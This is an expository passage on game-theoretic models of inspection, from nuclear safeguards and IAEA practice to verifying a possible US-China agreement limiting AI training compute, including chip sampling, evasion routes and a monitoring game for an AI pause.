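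Krieger and Avenhaus call safeguards effective if they make compliance the state's equilibrium strategy, and efficient if they achieve this at the lowest cost. To show that its system is effective in this sense, an inspectorate needs some idea of L and g, which depend on a government's security fears and on how other countries would react. Avenhaus and Krieger concede that in many applications analysts can estimate such quantities only very roughly or not at all.

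They reply that the inspector often doesn't need the estimates to choose its dates. The probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 don't depend on L or g. They minimise the longest expected detection time that the inspectee can achieve, so if any schedule deters a violation, this one does too. The inspector can therefore use it without knowing whether the inspectee is tempted. Avenhaus and Krieger find the same property in many other inspection games, although it can fail when there are several inspections and false alarms are possible. The inspector still needs the estimates to decide how many inspections to pay for, because that depends on whether T is below L/g.

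### False alarms

A seal is either broken or intact, so an inspector who checks seals may miss a violation but will not accuse a compliant state. Measurements of nuclear material can lead to both errors. If a plant's inventory measurement has a standard error of 3 kg and the inspector raises an alarm when more than 5 kg appears to be missing, a compliant plant will trigger an alarm about 5 per cent of the time, and a diversion of 8 kg will go undetected about 16 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold to 7 kg cuts false alarms to 1 per cent, but the diversion then goes undetected 37 per cent of the time.

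A false alarm hurts both sides, so a zero-sum game cannot represent it. The state comes under suspicion and is investigated, while the inspectorate spends money and loses credibility. Medical and biological researchers usually fix the false-alarm rate by convention, but Avenhaus and Krieger argue that in safeguards the consequences of a false alarm are serious enough that the model has to include them. Announcing the inspection plan in advance may then secure compliance that the inspector could not otherwise get, as it may on a single occasion.

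*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) combines false alarms with a critical time and shows when an inspection plan can still deter. Theorists have solved timing games with false alarms only where inspections can happen at any moment, not where they are limited to set dates. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, practitioners have not asked for either version.

### Dividing inspections among states

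When inspectors deal with a single state, choosing the effort that deters a violation amounts to choosing a detection probability, so they can plan with a technical figure without saying anything about the state's motives. They can no longer do this when they have to divide their effort among states with different incentives. Some IAEA administrators still wanted to compare states by technical measures, and the American statistician Carl Bennett objected that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

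The single-occasion game illustrates the difficulty. A state with a penalty factor of 1 complies if the probability of inspection is above 1/2, while a state with a factor of 4 complies if it is above 1/5. Suppose the inspectorate can make an average of 0.75 inspections across the two states. If it divides them equally, each state faces a probability of 0.375, so the first state violates. Giving 0.53 to the first and 0.22 to the second deters both. But the inspectorate would have to justify visiting one country more than twice as often as the other because it considers that country more tempted to cheat.

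*Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) treats verification as a game with many players and looks for the conditions under which inspections deter violations. This replaces a single technical measure with an explicit model of incentives, but analysts still have to specify each state's gains and losses.

An inspector may also have to choose between spreading effort over several states and concentrating it on one. Avenhaus and Marc Kilgour studied one inspector facing two inspectees and linked the better choice to how the detection probability rises with effort. Suppose the inspector can either split its effort evenly between two states or spend it all on one chosen at random, where it would be certain to detect a violation. Concentrating gives each state a detection probability of 1/2, so splitting is better if half the effort detects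 a violation 70 per cent of the time, and worse if it does so only 25 per cent of the time. The two options are equally good when the inspector is checking seals for a single broken one, because checking half the seals gives half the detection probability. Fixed overhead work at each site favours concentration.

Practitioners have also asked how to distribute a fixed total of inspections over several facilities of the same type within one country. For inspections on set dates, Avenhaus and Krieger report a solution only for a case with two facilities, three dates, two inspections and no errors.

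### Sites that nobody has declared

The sampling formula gives the chance of finding a broken seal among the casks on the inspector's list, but it doesn't cover secret plants. After the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states, the IAEA began a programme in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors wider access and more information. By June 2025, 144 states had such a protocol in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not.

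The IAEA now analyses acquisition paths, the sequences of steps by which a state could obtain one significant quantity of weapon-usable metal. One path in its glossary starts with the diversion of declared spent fuel, continues with secret reprocessing at a declared facility and ends with conversion to metal at an undeclared location. If inspectors have independent chances of 30, 20 and 10 per cent of detecting the three steps, they would detect at least one about half the time. If a path consists entirely of undeclared steps, inspectors have no listed site to sample.

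Morton Canty, Clemens Listner and colleagues have proposed treating a state's choice among paths to a nuclear weapon as a game, in which the state picks a path or complies and the inspector divides its effort among the paths. The state will look for any path on which the chance of detection is too low to deter it. Raising the detection probability at a declared store from 50 to 90 per cent therefore achieves little if a secret plant remains attractive and hard to find. The model helps an inspectorate see where extra effort would be wasted, but the detection probability for an unknown site is little more than a judgement.

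Inspectors may also lose access to sites they know about, and no choice of inspection dates or sample sizes can make up for that. The IAEA (2026) told its Board of Governors in June that all field verification in Iran had stopped in February.

### How the IAEA plans inspections today

In 2024 the IAEA finalised a revised procedure for planning safeguards state by state. Analysts first identify the acquisition paths open to a state and estimate whether each would take less than two years, two to five years, or more than five. Short paths and those involving sensitive material or processes, such as enrichment, receive higher detection goals. The analysts then set performance targets for detecting individual steps, for example a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. A group of IAEA specialists chooses the inspections and other measures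 and sets their frequency and intensity. For undeclared steps, the group combines field visits with analysis of information at headquarters.

By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the procedure to 45 states, all from the group for which it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The EU put that group at 75 states in a statement to the IAEA's board. For almost all of the 45, the expected average number of field activities a year stayed the same or fell.

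Like the game models, the procedure uses detection probabilities, time limits and the cost of each measure, but it does not model a state's incentives. In its path analysis, the IAEA does not judge whether a state intends to follow a path, and none of the six factors it uses to adapt safeguards to a state measures what the state would gain from a weapon or lose if caught. The agency can therefore treat states differently without accusing any of them, but meeting the targets does not prove deterrence in the game-theoretic sense.

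Theorists have worked closely with safeguards bodies. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a 2010 study for the European Commission's research centre, Avenhaus and Krieger distinguished 36 models, analysed four in detail and applied them to a spent-fuel store and a fuel factory. The German government funded their 2020 book through its IAEA support programme. These models are proposals, however, and they write there that calculations like the seal example "do not meet current IAEA practice". The agency uses a fixed non-detection probability, whatever the number of inspections, and the international community agrees on inspection frequencies and funds them.

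Current practice most closely resembles the models in its use of random inspections. The IAEA's glossary lists inspections at short notice and on random dates among its measures, and in 2025 the agency called better randomisation schemes key to effective and efficient safeguards. But an inspectorate could adopt such schemes on ordinary statistical grounds, so their use does not show that the IAEA derived its schedules from a game-theoretic model.

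## What can inspection games say about verifying an agreement on AI?

As of early December 2026, there is no international limit on AI development for inspectors to verify, and news reports on US-China talks mention no negotiations on one. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also wanted a human involved in any major military operation, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve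 humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no way of checking this.

Research on verification is further along than the diplomacy, though much of it has yet to be put into practice. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing before both countries could accept them.

### What inspectors would check

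Most proposals focus on computing power, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to count than ideas or software. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) favour a cap on the computation used in a single training run, which they describe as an indirect but objective proxy for risk. Regulators would have to keep revising the cap, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability.

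Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine three tasks for inspectors. The first is to locate the AI chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. For new chips, the time they take to respond to servers around the world could confirm their location. The second task is to show that known chips are not running a forbidden training run. A data centre would keep a record of what its chips did, and inspectors would re-run part of the work on computers both sides trust. The centre would also have to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The third task is to confirm that reported evaluations, meaning tests of a model's abilities or dangers, are authentic. Inspectors need to know that the model tested is the one the developer trained or uses.

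*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from an IAEA framework and divides the inspectors' task much as nuclear safeguards do. Inspectors have to check that declarations of chip use are accurate and that the declared uses comply with the rules. They also have to check that there are no undeclared uses, in known data centres or hidden ones.

### Ninety checks among 100,000 chips

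Suppose a country declares 100,000 AI chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden training run. Inspectors check 90 chips chosen at random from the list, and a check always reveals what a chip is being used for. Each check has a 95 per cent chance of missing the 5,000 chips, so the chance that all 90 checks miss them is about 0.95⁹⁰, or 1 per cent. The inspectors therefore have about a 99 per cent chance of finding the run.

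This is far easier than finding one broken seal among 100 casks, because one cask holds enough plutonium for a weapon, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips involved. If the same 5,000 chips were hidden among a million, the inspectors would need about 920 checks for the same result.

The 99 per cent figure depends on a complete list, perfect checks and a run concentrated in one period. The table changes one of these conditions at a time.

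| Change to the example | Chance that 90 checks find the run |
|---|---|
| **None** | 99% |
| **Half of the 5,000 chips are undeclared** | 90% |
| **All 5,000 chips are undeclared** | 0% |
| **A check recognises forbidden work one time in ten** | 36% |
| **The run uses 500 chips for ten times as long** | 36% |

The figure for imperfect checks assumes that each check fails independently. If the violator has found a way to hide the violation from every check, further checks don't raise the chance of detection. Checks may also produce false alarms. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 90 checks on a fully compliant country would produce at least one about 60 per cent of the time.

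Running on fewer chips for longer does not help the violator much if the inspectors keep checking. Ten rounds of 90 checks bring the chance of finding the 500-chip run back to 99 per cent, but the run has a one-in-four chance of going undetected through the first three rounds, so inspectors may find it too late to be useful. Splitting a run across sites helps the violator more when the rules exempt small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. A country could also combine a modest violation in declared data centres with another in hidden ones. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the size threshold for each category to allow for this, although small violations may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise with methods based on sampling.

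### The route least likely to be detected

As with the paths to a nuclear weapon, a violator will look for the route that inspectors cover least well. Baker and colleagues infer that the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance on that route. If inspectors would catch a forbidden run on declared chips 99 per cent of the time but one in a hidden data centre only 20 per cent of the time, the overall chance is 20 per cent, and better checks on declared chips would not raise it.

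One of Baker and colleagues' two stated simplifying assumptions is that no practical consideration, such as cost, pushes the violator towards a riskier route. Suppose that a country gains 10 from an undetected run and loses 10 if it is caught. Using declared chips, with a 40 per cent chance of detection, is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Using a hidden data centre, with a 20 per cent chance of detection, is worth 8 − 2 = 6, but only 1 if the centre costs 5 to build. The country would then use the declared chips, even though inspectors are twice as likely to catch it there. An inspector therefore has to compare what each route is worth to the violator, which requires the same estimates of gains and losses that nuclear inspectorates have avoided making.

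The other assumption is that the violator uses only one route for a violation. Spreading it over several routes can raise or lower the chance of detection. In the chip example, spreading would be a mistake, because moving only half of the run out of sight still leaves a 90 per cent chance of discovery.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification to strengthen the weakest route. The three technical layers use security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The three human layers rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. If each layer had an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation, all six together would have an 88 per cent chance, and the three human layers alone would have a 66 per cent chance. The human layers need relatively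 little preparation, but nobody knows how effective they would be. Violators will probably be able to circumvent the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

### A game about pausing AI development

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) asks how much detection would be enough. Gan models two countries, a leader and one six months behind, that may agree to pause work on more capable AI while continuing safety research. The model is meant to test proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. In each cell below, the leader's payoff is on the left.

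| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

In Gan's payoffs, surviving is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth 4, which the countries share equally unless one advances alone. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all the benefits is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer a mutual pause.

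The countries can first agree on a monitoring rate μ, the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce if a country were secretly advancing. A finding is useful only within a response window of w months, while the other country can still protect its position by restarting its own programme. The chance of a finding within that window is 1 − e^(−μw).

A country that advances secretly gets 1.0 if the other finds out in time and 3.2 if it doesn't. With a probability P of a timely finding, the average is 3.2 − 2.2P, compared with 2.5 for complying. Deterrence therefore requires P to be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. This is the threshold 1/(1 + b) from the simple inspection game, since the violator stands to gain 0.7 or lose 1.5, which makes b about 2.1. In terms of the monitoring rate, the condition is

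μ ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w.

With a window of 12 months, μ must be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average.

Each country also has to give up 27μ in advance for monitoring, and it will agree only if this is no more than the 1.5 it gains from a pause compared with a race. That limits μ to 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months.

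### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's model, a follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, although it is only six months behind. About 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this contribution disappears as the gap closes. But Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and needs less time to catch up.

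| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Lowest μ that deters | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| **12** | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each country with less than the payoff of 1.0 it gets from racing. Cooperation can be supported until month 18.9 at the latest, far short of Plan A's five years. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, that limit falls to month 10.9. A verified commitment to equal safety research raises it to month 25.5, because the commitment makes the pause more valuable.

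At half the monitoring cost, cooperation can be sustained until month 31.8. The model stops there because Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and a follower that began cheating after that date could not catch up before the planned restart. At twice the cost, the countries would never agree.

The countries fix the monitoring rate and pay for it before either decides whether to cheat. This makes the game more like inspector leadership than Dresher's contest, in which the inspector makes a new choice on each occasion. Findings also arrive at a constant average rate, so there is no last inspection for a violator to wait for. Neither country can save money by monitoring less later, because the money is already spent, but the result still depends on the monitors working at the agreed rate.

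The required rate looks modest compared with the chip example. If a random check has a 5 per cent chance of finding the forbidden run, about eight checks a year would produce the initial μ of 0.032. But a violator can choose how to cheat, so monitoring must also achieve this rate against hidden data centres, which random checks of declared chips can't detect.

### How much depends on the assumptions

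Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and writes that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The dates are sensitive to these choices. For example, if the leader expected to get 55 per cent of the control in a race, rather than half, the follower would have less to gain from a pause, and cooperation would end at month 10.8.

The results depend even more on the probability of catastrophe. In the scenario on which Gan bases the model of AI progress, a race from the start carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. The leader would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation can be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28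 per cent risk, a pause is worth so little that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1.

Even when the conditions hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. A country that expects the other to advance gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing, and monitoring does not change this. Gan's result shows that a pause can be stable, but not that the countries will reach one.

When rivals are closer together, one can overtake the other sooner. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Neither country would pay for that much, but an agreement could start if monitoring cost half as much. If the two countries are equally capable, a secret advance puts one of them ahead immediately, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is not decisive. If a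 decisive lead is equivalent to 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, but if six months' worth is enough, cooperation can never start.

The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat for the leader. In Gan's calibration, a leader that waited out the whole pause while the follower cheated would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower could not achieve a decisive breakout.

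Monitoring can deter breakouts even if it would usually fail to catch them. At the threshold, 68 per cent of attempted breakouts would succeed. Governments that calculate as the model assumes would not attempt one, but a government that overestimates its gains or underestimates the monitoring may. Cutting the success rate to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would require a μ of 0.19 and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Even at the highest rate the countries would pay for, monitoring would have only a 49 per cent chance of finding a breakout within 12 months.

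Gan also assumes that every finding is true. If a false finding led the other side to restart, both countries would lose the 1.5 they gain from the pause.

### When transparency is a threat

Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to show compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan cites the argument but counts only the resources spent on monitoring. Suppose that inspections in the example also caused each country a security loss of 0.3. Only 1.2 would then be left for monitoring, the shortest workable window would rise to 8.6 months, and cooperation would end at about month 12 instead of month 18.9. A security loss of 0.64 or more would rule out the agreement from the start.

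The problem is acute for AI, because the evidence that would prove compliance includes trained models, data and algorithms that a rival could copy and use. Locations are less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. For the more sensitive evidence, they propose checks that reveal only whether a model passed a test. Both sides would examine the test program in advance, the inspected country would supply its model in encrypted form, and secure hardware would run the test and release a signed "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has used this technology in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined. However, Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of the hardware, and a government would have to trust it with some of its most valuable secrets.

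Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. But wider access gives a rival more opportunities to learn secrets, the difficulty Coe and Vaynman describe. A confidential test of declared work also cannot rule out a hidden data centre. National intelligence can help find one, but Baker and colleagues say its disadvantages include that it is more adversarial and that its findings would be hard for third parties to verify.
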